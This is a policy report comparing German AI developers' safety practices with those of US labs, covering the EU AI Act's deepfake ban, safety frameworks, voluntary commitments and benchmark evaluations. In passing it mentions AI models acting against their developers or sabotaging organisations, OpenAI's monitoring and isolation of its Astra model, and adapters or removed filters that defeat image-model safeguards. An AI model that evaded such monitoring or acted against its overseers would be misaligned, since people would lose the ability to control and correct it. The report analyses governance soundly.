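The Act's general exemption for free and open-source AI systems does not cover banned practices, so releasing a system under the Apache licence is no defence. But several uncertainties make it hard to say how the ban applies to FLUX.

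It is unclear whether a file of weights counts as an AI system under the AI Act. The Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Black Forest Labs publishes its open models with code for running them, which makes them look more like a system, but a court might disagree.

The phrase "significant technical modification" matters even more, because deleting a filter from the code takes a minute and should not count as significant. Such a filter therefore gives the developer of an open model only weak protection against the ban, and the developer has to rely mostly on safeguards in the weights. This favours Black Forest Labs, which filters its training data and trains its models to avoid forbidden images.

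Adapters are much harder to classify. Training one seems like a significant modification, but downloading a ready-made one takes a few clicks. If both count as significant under the law, Black Forest Labs is not responsible under the ban for what FLUX produces with an adapter. If using a ready-made adapter does not count, the company's safeguards have to withstand commonly shared adapters, which Cinder's evaluation did not cover.

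According to guidance in the regulation's introduction, "adequate" safeguards should match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of forbidden material. Cinder's comparison with rival open models is useful evidence that Black Forest Labs meets the standard of its industry, but much weaker evidence that the remaining risk is low enough. A regulator could ask for the absolute failure rates, which the company has not published.

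Correcting misuse is also difficult when the developer can't recall a model. The regulation therefore requires only corrections that are reasonable given how the developer released the system, and it specifically mentions open-source releases. For FLUX, that might mean publishing a safer version and asking websites to remove harmful adapters, which Black Forest Labs says it already does. This partly answers Brooks' complaint that the law holds open developers to limits that only closed ones can meet.

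FLUX.1 [dev], which Black Forest Labs trained before joining the Internet Watch Foundation, may be more exposed than FLUX.2. The developers of the rival models that did worse in Cinder's tests have even more reason to worry if they offer those models in the EU.

Campaigners disagree about how much responsibility open developers should bear for misuse of their models. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German organisation that studies the effects of algorithms on society, argued before the final text that providers who take proper precautions should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems. The final text largely adopts that view. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) say the rules should also cover the misuse of open-weight models. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, including 46 women, named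 in connection with deepfake pornography. Manipulated sexual images of eight members were still online. Most of the rest appeared only in search records or on pages advertising an undressing tool beside their name.

That study shows the harm is common, but it does not identify the models behind the images, so it can't show how much a stricter rule for open weights would help. AlgorithmWatch is right that developers shouldn't be liable for everything strangers do with a model. But it seems fair to expect them to test for the most common kind of misuse before release, and for FLUX that includes testing with adapters.

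The Commission may settle some of this soon. It has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). A clear statement about adapters would probably change how Black Forest Labs tests its models more than either code it signed.

### Who enforces the rules?

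Until August 2026, a developer that ignored the duties for general-purpose models faced little immediate risk from the Commission. Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

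The fixed amount makes the fine a serious threat to small companies. Cohere had revenue of $240 million in 2025, so 3% would be about $7 million, but the maximum fine would still be €15 million. The Commission has to take into account what a company promised in a code of practice when it sets a fine, so signing has some legal value, although breaking a promise in the code is not in itself an offence.

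Breaking the ban on sexual deepfake systems can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The maximum for failing to mark AI-generated content is lower, at €15 million or 3%. For both offences, the Act caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at whichever amount is lower. A small or medium-sized company with a turnover of €40 million would face at most €2.8 million for breaking the ban.

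Enforcement has started with the duty to publish training data summaries. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news outlet Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied. The apparent lack of summaries for FLUX.2 would be easy for the office to notice and for Black Forest Labs to fix.

The omnibus also changed who supervises the companies' products. When the same company develops both a model and the system built on it, the AI Office alone now supervises the system, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. It would therefore generally supervise Black Forest Labs' hosted image service, and PhariaAI when it runs on Kolibri. If a customer runs PhariaAI on a Mistral model, national authorities supervise it.

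## Do they have safety frameworks like those of US labs?

As of early December 2026, neither Aleph Alpha nor Black Forest Labs appears to have published a frontier safety framework. No German company signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, in which developers promised to write one. Black Forest Labs has several parts of a framework, but only for sexual imagery. Aleph Alpha will probably come under Cohere's framework if the two companies' merger closes. That would be only a small improvement, because Cohere's framework ranked last of twelve in an outside assessment.

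### The parts of a framework

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that have published one. The frameworks differ a lot, but the more detailed ones name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them, describe tests, and tie safeguards to the thresholds. They also state when the developer will stop developing or deploying a model, and provide for some outside review.

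The lists of dangerous capabilities overlap but are not identical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and models that might act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the automation of research. Its table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, which is surprising because METR listed cyber operations among the threats in an earlier version.

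Thresholds define how much of an ability is too much, and OpenAI sets two for each category. A model is "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a threat itself through connected laboratory equipment. Keeping the comparison fixed at 2021 is sensible because each new model would otherwise raise the baseline and make the next one seem less dangerous.

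Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the closest to being numerical. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also met if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress, so that two years' worth happens in one. For example, if developers normally triple their computing power each year and also get three times as much out of it, progress is ninefold a year, and doubling the pace would make it 81-fold. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models and not on what it has observed.

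Google DeepMind gives the clearest account of testing. It runs "early warning evaluations" before it first releases a new frontier model, and sets an alert level below each critical threshold. The gap is meant to cover any capabilities the model might gain before the next full test. Testers also give the model extra tools and computing power, because users will do the same and because plain questions alone can miss what the model could do inside a well-built program.

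OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows how a threshold can trigger safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026 the company decided that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company began to monitor everything Astra did with tools and moved the model's training and testing into more isolated environments. If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule it out within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation being monitored. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests confirmed that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit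 them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It attributed the slowdown partly to the evidence about Astra and partly to a security incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The framework's rule is simpler. OpenAI will not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and the word "sufficiently" gives the company a lot of discretion. Google DeepMind allows itself even more, since it may consider whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public.

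Outside review is the least developed part of these frameworks. Anthropic must get a public review from at least one outside organisation if a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see nearly everything, but they can only comment. The chief executive and another Anthropic official make the decision, which in some cases needs the board's approval. Google DeepMind involves outsiders only "where required or appropriate", and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the latest version of its framework, calls the new governance section thin.

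These frameworks fall well short of a gold standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the top score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%. Most developers scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified, and seven scored zero for internal audits.

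Aviation is a harsh standard for such a young industry. The scores also measure companies' written commitments, which may be better or worse than their practices. They predate Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's 2026 revisions. Still, the vagueness that Stelling and colleagues criticise is easy to find. Companies often use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" where a reader wants to know what they will do.

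### How the German companies compare

The table compares the two companies' published documents with the six parts. Either company may have an internal policy that it has not published.

| Part | Aleph Alpha | Black Forest Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Named dangerous capabilities | None found; Pharia-1's model card forbids certain uses, such as terrorism and malicious code | Making CSAM and NCII; none found for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control |
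| Thresholds | None found | None found; results compared with rival models |
| Tests | Rate of unsafe answers for Pharia-1; no dangerous-capability tests in its model card | About 3,800 attacks on FLUX.2, at several stages of training |
| Safeguards tied to thresholds | Refusal training in one version of Pharia-1, not tied to a threshold | Data filtering, fine-tuning and filters, not tied to a threshold |
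| Rule for stopping | None found | None found, although tests inform the release decision |
| Outside review | None found | Cinder tests the models; nobody outside reviews the release decision |

Black Forest Labs has substantive entries in four of the six rows. It is ahead of many large labs in one respect, because it had the same tests run on competitors' models and published the comparison, though without the absolute failure rates.

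Black Forest Labs lacks a rule for deciding whether to release a model. If Cinder's final tests of a new model found that 3% of attacks succeeded, and a competitor was about to release a similar model, Black Forest Labs could delay, release the weights anyway, or offer the model only on its own servers. It has published nothing that would let an outsider predict its choice or object to it afterwards. Adding a maximum failure rate would be enough to turn its current practice into a narrow but useful framework.

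Cinder measures how often a model produces forbidden images and reports to Black Forest Labs, while Anthropic's reviewers judge whether Anthropic's reasoning about the risk is sound and publish their own findings. Black Forest Labs could arrange something similar fairly easily by letting Cinder publish its full results.

Aleph Alpha has much less of a safety framework. Its 2024 test of unsafe answers was a good start, but the prompts covered general harmful content, and a model that gives safe answers on most subjects can still be very good at finding security flaws. Training Kolibri to abstain when evidence is missing does not address this either.

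### Who signed the voluntary commitments?

No German company appears on any of the lists below.

| Commitment | Who joined | German companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15 companies, including OpenAI, Cohere and Stability AI | None |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; Amazon and Meta in 2024 | None of these six |
| Thorn and All Tech Is Human principles, April 2024 | The first ten included Google, Mistral and Stability AI | None of the first ten |
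| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies, including Cohere and Mistral | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, as named in December | None of these six |

The two White House lists provide little information about German developers. In 2023 the American government mainly asked American companies to test their models before release, protect the weights from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the six companies in the 2026 accord agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. There was little reason to expect Aleph Alpha, which is based in Heidelberg, to be in that group. The absence of Black Forest Labs is slightly more informative because it has an American parent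 or sister company and an office in San Francisco, but it is far smaller than the six companies.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which the largest developers share safety research. It admits companies that develop frontier models, and Aleph Alpha would probably not qualify.

The Seoul list is the most informative, because its signatories promised to publish a framework and came from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as well as the United States. Aleph Alpha could have been a natural candidate. Black Forest Labs had not yet launched when the first sixteen companies signed, but four more joined later, so its launch date does not fully explain its absence.

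METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that signed the commitments at Seoul but had not published a framework, including Mistral, the only signatory from the EU. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on devices. That leaves eight of the twenty signatories without a framework for severe risks from frontier models. Mistral, the German companies' closest European rival, was therefore no further along than they were, although it had promised a framework and they had not.

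### Using Thorn's guidance and signing its principles

The child-safety principles are the most relevant to Black Forest Labs. Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, drew them up with All Tech Is Human, a network for people who work on technology and society. Signatories promise to keep abuse material out of their training data, test whether their models can produce it, keep looking for misuse after release, and publish their progress.

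Black Forest Labs says that its safeguards "incorporate best practices" from Thorn, the American standards agency NIST and the British media regulator Ofcom. The company claims only to use Thorn's guidance. It does not claim to have signed Thorn's principles, and there is no clear public record that it has.

Black Forest Labs already does much of what it would commit to by signing the principles. It filters its data with help from the Internet Watch Foundation, tests its models before release, and sends takedown requests. Signing would mainly add a worthwhile duty to report progress. For example, regularly publishing the number of takedown requests would fill one of the larger gaps in what is known about its work.

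But a company can sign the child-safety principles and still have a serious problem with sexual deepfakes. One of the first ten signatories was Civitai, a site where people share altered image models. Black Forest Labs mentions that Civitai is still improving its moderation of adapters meant for making non-consensual sexual images. Those images mostly depict adults, whom the principles do not cover.

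Stability AI's signature is more relevant to the comparison because it also develops open image models. It signed both Thorn's principles and the 2023 White House commitments, so openness did not prevent it from signing either.

### What Cohere's framework covers

Cohere signed the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024, and published its safety framework in February 2025. If the merger closes, Aleph Alpha will become part of a company that has promised more on safety than any German developer has.

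The framework mostly covers the ordinary risks of business software. Cohere (2025) discusses insecure code, stolen data, malware, child sexual abuse material, and discrimination when a model summarises job applications. It rates each harm by likelihood and severity for a business customer. Its security measures are detailed and look sensible. They include strict limits on which staff can access unreleased weights, and tests before major releases in which outsiders try to break into the software. Customers can also choose how strict a model should be, so a publisher writing about a war can allow descriptions of violence that an employer might forbid.

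Cohere deliberately leaves out thresholds for catastrophic risk. It argues that research on such risks is immature, and that studies of biological weapons often don't compare a language model with an ordinary internet search or cover the steps that come after obtaining the information. It therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

This position was reasonable in February 2025, and some of the early studies did have those flaws, but it is harder to defend now. Cyberattacks are observable, and OpenAI has measured the ability to carry them out well enough to change how it trains its models. Dangerous hacking ability therefore meets Cohere's own test and belongs in the next version of its framework.

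Of the nine elements METR looked for, Cohere's framework had four, the fewest of the twelve frameworks. It had protection for the weights, safeguards for released models, some accountability and a plan for updates. It had no capability thresholds, no conditions for halting development or release, no promise to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, and no schedule for evaluations. Stelling and colleagues gave it 8%. The score is low partly because their criteria concern catastrophic risk and Cohere's framework is about something else, but the commitments Cohere signed at Seoul focused on catastrophic risk.

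Cohere's rule for releasing a model, which it calls its "bright line", is that a new model is acceptable if tests show no significant regression from the company's earlier models. The rule is clear, and it is more than Black Forest Labs has published, but it is badly suited to detecting new dangers. For example, an old model might comply with 5% of requests for malicious code but never produce code that works. If a new model also complies with 5% but its code works, the refusal rate has not regressed, yet the new model is far more dangerous. Because the rule compares models only with their predecessors, it also permits any flaws the first model had.

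### Will it apply to Aleph Alpha's models?

Cohere's safety framework will probably cover Aleph Alpha's future models, though neither company seems to have said so. The combined company will operate as Cohere, and it would be strange for it to apply the framework to models from Toronto but not to those from Heidelberg. When Cohere announced the signed agreement, it stressed sovereignty and did not settle the question of safety testing. Until regulators approve the deal, Aleph Alpha is a separate company and the framework does not bind it.

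It is also unclear who would decide on releases, and a framework works only if somebody has the power to block one. Cohere's chief executive delegates the final say over a release to the chief scientist. Aleph Alpha's co-founder Samuel Weinbach is due to become chief research officer, but the companies have not said whether he would have any authority over releases.

The larger problem is that parts of Cohere's reasoning do not fit Kolibri. Cohere rates malicious use as unlikely in a business because employers control what their staff do with company software. That is true of a bank's internal assistant, but anyone can download Kolibri, and most of those people have no employer monitoring how they use it. If Cohere wants to keep releasing models like Kolibri under the Apache licence, it will need to reassess the likelihood of malware and fraud for each one.

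### The American standard keeps changing

Anthropic's original policy contained the strongest promise in the industry. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026.

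Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

This argument has some merit, but every developer in a race would like it to be true, and any of Anthropic's competitors could use it too. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when all the relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, in which case Anthropic must match them. Anthropic would need to know about other companies' unreleased models to tell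 whether either situation applies, and it concedes that it will often lack the information it needs.

Nine months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The written conditions probably did not require it, because Anthropic has no clear lead over OpenAI. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

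Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, then paused more than the new one seems to require. OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, which dates from April 2025, but as of early December no replacement appears to be public. Google DeepMind is on the fourth version of its framework in two and a half years.

The German companies' lack of written frameworks matters because such frameworks let outsiders see when a company weakens its commitments. GovAI could identify what Anthropic had dropped because Anthropic had written it down, and the company had to explain itself in public. If Black Forest Labs accepted a higher failure rate for its next model than it did for FLUX.2, nobody outside the company would be able to tell.

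California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how its practices meet that law and the EU code. Neither German company is likely to be large enough for the California law to apply, and the EU code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The comparison is therefore partly between companies with different legal obligations.

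### Do smaller developers need a framework?

The case against is mainly about proportion. Aleph Alpha trained Kolibri with about a twentieth of the amount of computation above which the EU presumes systemic risk, and stronger open models were already available. If those models have not enabled a catastrophe, Kolibri is very unlikely to. Anthropic itself recommends that whoever decides which developers must make a formal case for safety try "to spare smaller AI developers from unnecessary compliance burden".

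That burden would be heavy for a small company that copied a large one. Anthropic has to share its full risk reports with at least 200 of its employees, while Black Forest Labs has only 100 people and Aleph Alpha probably has fewer than 200. Anthropic also plans research into protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers, which would be a waste of money for a company about to publish its weights. Much of an American framework would also be irrelevant to FLUX, because an image generator cannot write a computer virus.

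These are good reasons not to copy Anthropic's policy, but weaker reasons to have no policy at all, particularly for companies that release open weights. When OpenAI suspected that Astra had crossed a threshold, it could tighten its monitoring within days because it still controlled every copy. Aleph Alpha could not do that with Kolibri. A developer of open models has to act before release, so it needs to decide in advance which results would change its plans.

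Progress is also fast enough that "far from the threshold" may not stay true for long. If Aleph Alpha's models trail the best American ones by two years, one of them would match Astra's hacking ability in September 2028. The two-year gap is an assumption, and the merger could shorten it. Cohere took nine months from signing at Seoul to publishing a framework, and building and checking the tests would take longer still. Aleph Alpha would not have to start today, but it would be unwise to wait until one of its models proved unexpectedly capable.

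The case for waiting is also weaker for new kinds of model. A small developer of language models can adopt a larger lab's thresholds when it needs them, but Black Forest Labs cannot do this for FLUX 3 Action, because none of the three American frameworks has a threshold for a robot that injures someone. For realistic video with sound, the closest standard is Google DeepMind's category of harmful manipulation, which was not designed for video generators. Black Forest Labs would therefore have to write any sensible limits for these models itself.

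A proportionate framework could be short. METR's *Published company policies* links to an example draft, "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI", intended for developers in roughly this position. Magic, an American startup that builds coding models, committed to developing detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deployed a frontier model, which required little work while its models were weak. Google DeepMind does a quick first check of some models behind the frontier, using features such as size and general benchmark scores to decide whether a full assessment is necessary.

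Aleph Alpha could adopt the same two-step approach. It would set a score on a programming benchmark above which it must test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, and state what test result would stop it from publishing the weights. Most new models would need only the first step, which uses benchmarks the company already runs.

Black Forest Labs has a weaker case that its models are too far behind the frontier to need a safety framework. In February it described itself as the only European and American lab "releasing frontier open-weight models for visual generation".

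## What do other German AI developers do?

Judging by three other German developers, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs are typical in having published no plan for catastrophic risk, but unusual in having signed both EU codes. OpenGPT-X and Soofi, two publicly funded projects that train language models, have focused on openness, control over data and inoffensive output. Helsing, which builds military AI, has written mostly about which countries may buy its products. As of early December 2026, there is no clear public sign that any of the three has tested whether a model could help cause a catastrophe.

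### Teuken-7B

The OpenGPT-X project trained Teuken-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, from scratch in all 24 official EU languages. Two institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, a large German research organisation, led the project, and the economics ministry paid about €14 million, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Multilingual and Open Source*. Aleph Alpha was a partner, and its co-founder Samuel Weinbach co-wrote the paper on the model with many others.

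At the November 2024 launch, the project's backers presented safety mainly as a matter of control. Franziska Brantner, then a state secretary at the ministry, praised the secure use of sensitive company data. Bernhard Grill, director of one of the two institutes, said that with German-built models, carmakers and hospitals would not have to rely on someone else's "black box". A hospital that runs Teuken-7B on its own machines keeps its patients' files on site, but this does not affect whether the model's answers are harmful.

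The researchers did run one safety test, reported in *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (Ali, Fromm and colleagues, 2024). They used PolygloToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for a model to continue, in German, English, French, Italian and Spanish. An automated tool, the Perspective API, then scored each reply from 0 to 1 for toxicity, roughly how rude or hateful it was. Replies scoring 0.5 or higher count as toxic on this benchmark.

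| Model | Toxic replies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Teuken-7B-Instruct | 7.6% | 0.152 |
| Bloomz-7B1 | 10.6% | 0.134 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 14.0% | 0.183 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 17.3% | 0.219 |
| Aya-23-8B | 17.6% | 0.218 |
| Occiglot-7B-eu5-Instruct | 19.3% | 0.226 |
| Salamandra-7B-Instruct | 19.6% | 0.230 |

The publicly funded Teuken-7B gave the fewest toxic replies. It also comes first on "expected toxicity", which Ali and colleagues calculate by multiplying the share of toxic replies by the average toxicity score. That calculation would make sense if the average covered only the toxic replies, but such an average could not be below 0.5, the threshold for counting a reply as toxic. The average must cover all the replies, so it is already the expected toxicity, and Bloomz did slightly better on it.

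Each model had only one attempt per prompt. With ten attempts, the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic reply from Teuken-7B could stay at about 7.6% if the same few prompts always produced the toxic replies, or rise as high as 55% if every prompt were equally risky.

The ranking also depends heavily on the kind of test. In Aleph Alpha's 2024 comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer unsafe answers than Mistral 7B, but it was the more toxic of the two on PolygloToxicityPrompts. This is probably because Aleph Alpha used prompts designed to elicit unsafe answers, and Meta had trained Llama to avoid giving them, while PolygloToxicityPrompts mostly tests whether a model adopts an offensive tone. A polite phishing email would score close to zero for toxicity. Ali and colleagues therefore go too far when they recommend Teuken-7B for "safety-focused applications" in general. Their main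 results also don't include a test for bias.

OpenGPT-X was due to end in March 2025, more than three months before the EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models, so the project itself could hardly have signed it, though its partners could have. Because the project was temporary, it is also less clear who should correct the model if someone finds a serious flaw years later.

### Soofi S

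Several of the same researchers later built Soofi S, a German and English model, in a project that began in November 2025. The economics ministry is providing about €20 million for the project, which involves six research institutions and two startups. The German AI Association, which supported self-regulation for model developers in 2023, coordinates them.

Soofi S resembles Aleph Alpha's Kolibri in design and scale. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 31.6 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 26.68 trillion tokens. These figures imply about 5 × 10²³ training operations, a twentieth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A larger model, Soofi L, was already in training in July. If trained on the same amount of text, it would need about 62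 billion active parameters to reach that level.

Soofi has at least assigned people to work on safety. According to L3S's *Soofi Enters Testing Phase with Its Language Model*, researchers at L3S, a research centre in Hannover, are trying to stop the models from making offensive or discriminatory statements, giving dangerous instructions or disclosing confidential information. They also study how well the models reflect German and European values. Of all the work by these projects, the work on dangerous instructions comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk, but L3S does not specify which instructions it means. They could range from how to mix cleaning products to how to grow a pathogen.

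The published results cover much less than the plans. Droste and colleagues compare Soofi S with 15 other models on programming, mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and German, but their evaluation includes no test of harmful output. In the model card for the base version, Soofi gives an honest warning, normal for a base model, that the model has not been "aligned, or safety-tuned", and makes developers who build on it responsible for adding guardrails.

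The version trained to follow instructions needs more documentation, because people will talk to it. In a copy of its preview card in FriendliAI's *Soofi S Instruct Preview*, all three fields in the section on bias, including the one for measures taken against it, contain only "TODO", as do most of the privacy fields. The card rules out using the model for life-critical decisions unless someone has independently validated it. Soofi refers readers to the base model's card for training details on Isar, one of two versions trained to reason step by step.

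These were previews, and Soofi may have filled the gaps since. It also deserves credit for releasing the model in stages. A closed beta is the best time to test an open model for dangerous abilities. *The Decoder* reported in July that the consortium had released Soofi S, but in August the model card still described a closed beta with selected partners: "It is not an open release." On 7 September, *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026) reported that the consortium was preparing the general release.

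Money was probably not the main obstacle to more safety testing. Training took about 253,000 chip-hours, which would cost around $1 million at an assumed $4 an hour. The grant also has to pay for staff at eight organisations, but some of it could have paid for a few thousand adversarial prompts and people to judge the answers.

### What outsiders found in Soofi's training data

Soofi is more open about its training data than Aleph Alpha or Black Forest Labs. Droste and colleagues list every source they used, how much text it supplied and how often the model was trained on it. They also list the sources they rejected. They estimate that outsiders could rebuild about 99% of the training mixture. The main exception is a licensed archive of 193 million German newspaper and trade-press articles.

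This openness soon exposed a mistake. The team had added rephrased practice questions from 25 standard tests to the training data. One of the tests, GPQA, consists of very difficult science questions and has no practice set. All its real questions are in a single file, which a popular data-sharing site labels "train" by default. Soofi's software selected files by that label, so the model trained on rephrased versions of the real test questions.

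Members of the public noticed this in the published dataset. By 24 July, eleven days after The Decoder's first article on the model, its *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) included the consortium's correction. Soofi withdrew its GPQA scores, recalculated the averages for all 16 models and now checks its training data for overlap with the tests. It also disclosed that the problem affected three other tests. One was TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, so a high score on it would be poor evidence that Soofi S tells the truth.

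Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer argues that the incident shows the value of openness, and he is right about this kind of error. If a closed developer had made the same mistake, the public would probably never have known. But the error was harmless, and a dangerous ability that outsiders discovered after release would be much harder to fix.

The team had missed the problem in its monitoring. During the later stage of training, the model's score on the hardest GPQA questions rose from 32.3 to 43.4, but gradually and by no more than its scores on some unaffected tests. A safety score could also be inflated without anyone noticing if the test's questions and model answers leaked into the training data. Developers who use such scores to decide whether to release a model should keep some of their test questions private.

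### Helsing

Helsing, founded in 2021 and based in Munich, sells AI to armed forces. Its products include the HX-2 attack drone, and it works on AI-enabled electronic warfare for the German Eurofighter, according to its company profile at Defence IQ.

Helsing's best-known ethical commitment is to sell only to democracies. The company writes in *Dedication To Mission* that it uses "quantitative and qualitative guidelines" to assess possible customer countries, and that its internal ethics processes must be transparent and standardised. Contrary Research, which profiles startups for investors, reports that Helsing at first relied on the Economist's Democracy Index. The index did not settle harder cases, such as countries that are only partly democratic or whose conduct in war is in doubt. Helsing holds ethics workshops for all staff, but its co-founders make the final decision.

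Moving beyond the index was sensible, because an elected government can still bomb civilians. But it also made the policy harder to check, because anyone can look up a country's score, while outsiders can't easily tell whether the founders have applied their guidelines consistently, especially when a large contract is at stake.

Helsing describes the topic of a "human-in-loop" as well established. The phrase usually means that a person must approve an attack before a weapon carries it out. The principle is widely accepted, but how much it protects people depends on how it is applied. An operator who has five seconds to approve each of 40 targets is in the loop but can't exercise much judgement. If the enemy jams a drone's radio link, the operator can't send approval, so the drone's makers must decide in advance whether it should turn back or continue to a target that someone approved earlier.

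Rules about customers and approval govern how people use a weapon, but they don't address the chance that the AI itself fails. If a software update caused a targeting model to mistake buses for troop carriers, every drone with that update would have the same fault, and a hurried operator might approve the strikes. Of the German developers discussed so far, Helsing works in the field where a model's error could most directly kill people. The public would learn more about its safety from published results of tests for such errors than from a list of approved countries, though an army may have good reasons to keep those results secret.

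### Who signed the EU codes?

In September 2026, the European Commission's list of signatories to the general-purpose AI code did not include Soofi, any of Soofi's partners, or Helsing. The European Commission's (2026) list for the code on marking AI-generated content, updated on 18 November, does not include them either. Other German companies signed that code, including Lufthansa and Parloa, a Berlin startup that makes AI agents for customer service.

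Helsing's absence means little, because the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. Soofi's absence is also easy to excuse while its models are in a closed beta. Soofi has already published most of what the EU's training data summary requires, so signing at least the transparency and copyright chapters after a general release would take little extra work. The consortium may find it harder to settle which partner should sign on its behalf.

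DeepL, the translation company in Cologne, and SAP, Germany's largest software company, also train AI models, but neither is on either list. A model that only translates may be too narrow to count as general-purpose, which could explain DeepL's absence from the first code. SAP signed the July 2026 letter on open weights, which contains no promise to test anything.

### Why does catastrophic risk get so little attention?

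The people who pay for German AI mostly worry about depending on foreign suppliers. Jörg Bienert, who speaks for Soofi, told Ermisch that a US decision in June 2026 to cut off foreign companies' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had been a wake-up call. He was concerned that German companies could lose a powerful model overnight. A freely downloadable German alternative solves that problem but slightly increases the risk of someone using such a model to cause a catastrophe.

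Customers reinforce this focus. A manufacturer choosing a language model wants to know where its data will go, whether the answers are correct and whether using the model is legal. It has little reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger design a virus, because the manufacturer would bear almost none of the harm.

Black Forest Labs does more testing than the others probably because misuse of its models is easy to see. A sexual deepfake has an identifiable victim, and journalists can often find out which image generator made it. But people can rarely tell which language model wrote a fraudulent email, so a developer like Soofi faces less public pressure over misuse.

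Teuken-7B and Soofi S are also arguably too far behind the frontier to need much testing, but their successors may not be. Bienert told Ermisch that the consortium will concentrate on larger, more powerful models if the project continues. The consortium already wants Soofi's models to write code and operate other software.

The economics ministry paid for both language models, so it is well placed to change this. It could make its next grant conditional on testing whether the model can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons before anyone publishes the weights. L3S already works on dangerous instructions within the consortium, so the ministry would not have to build a team from scratch.
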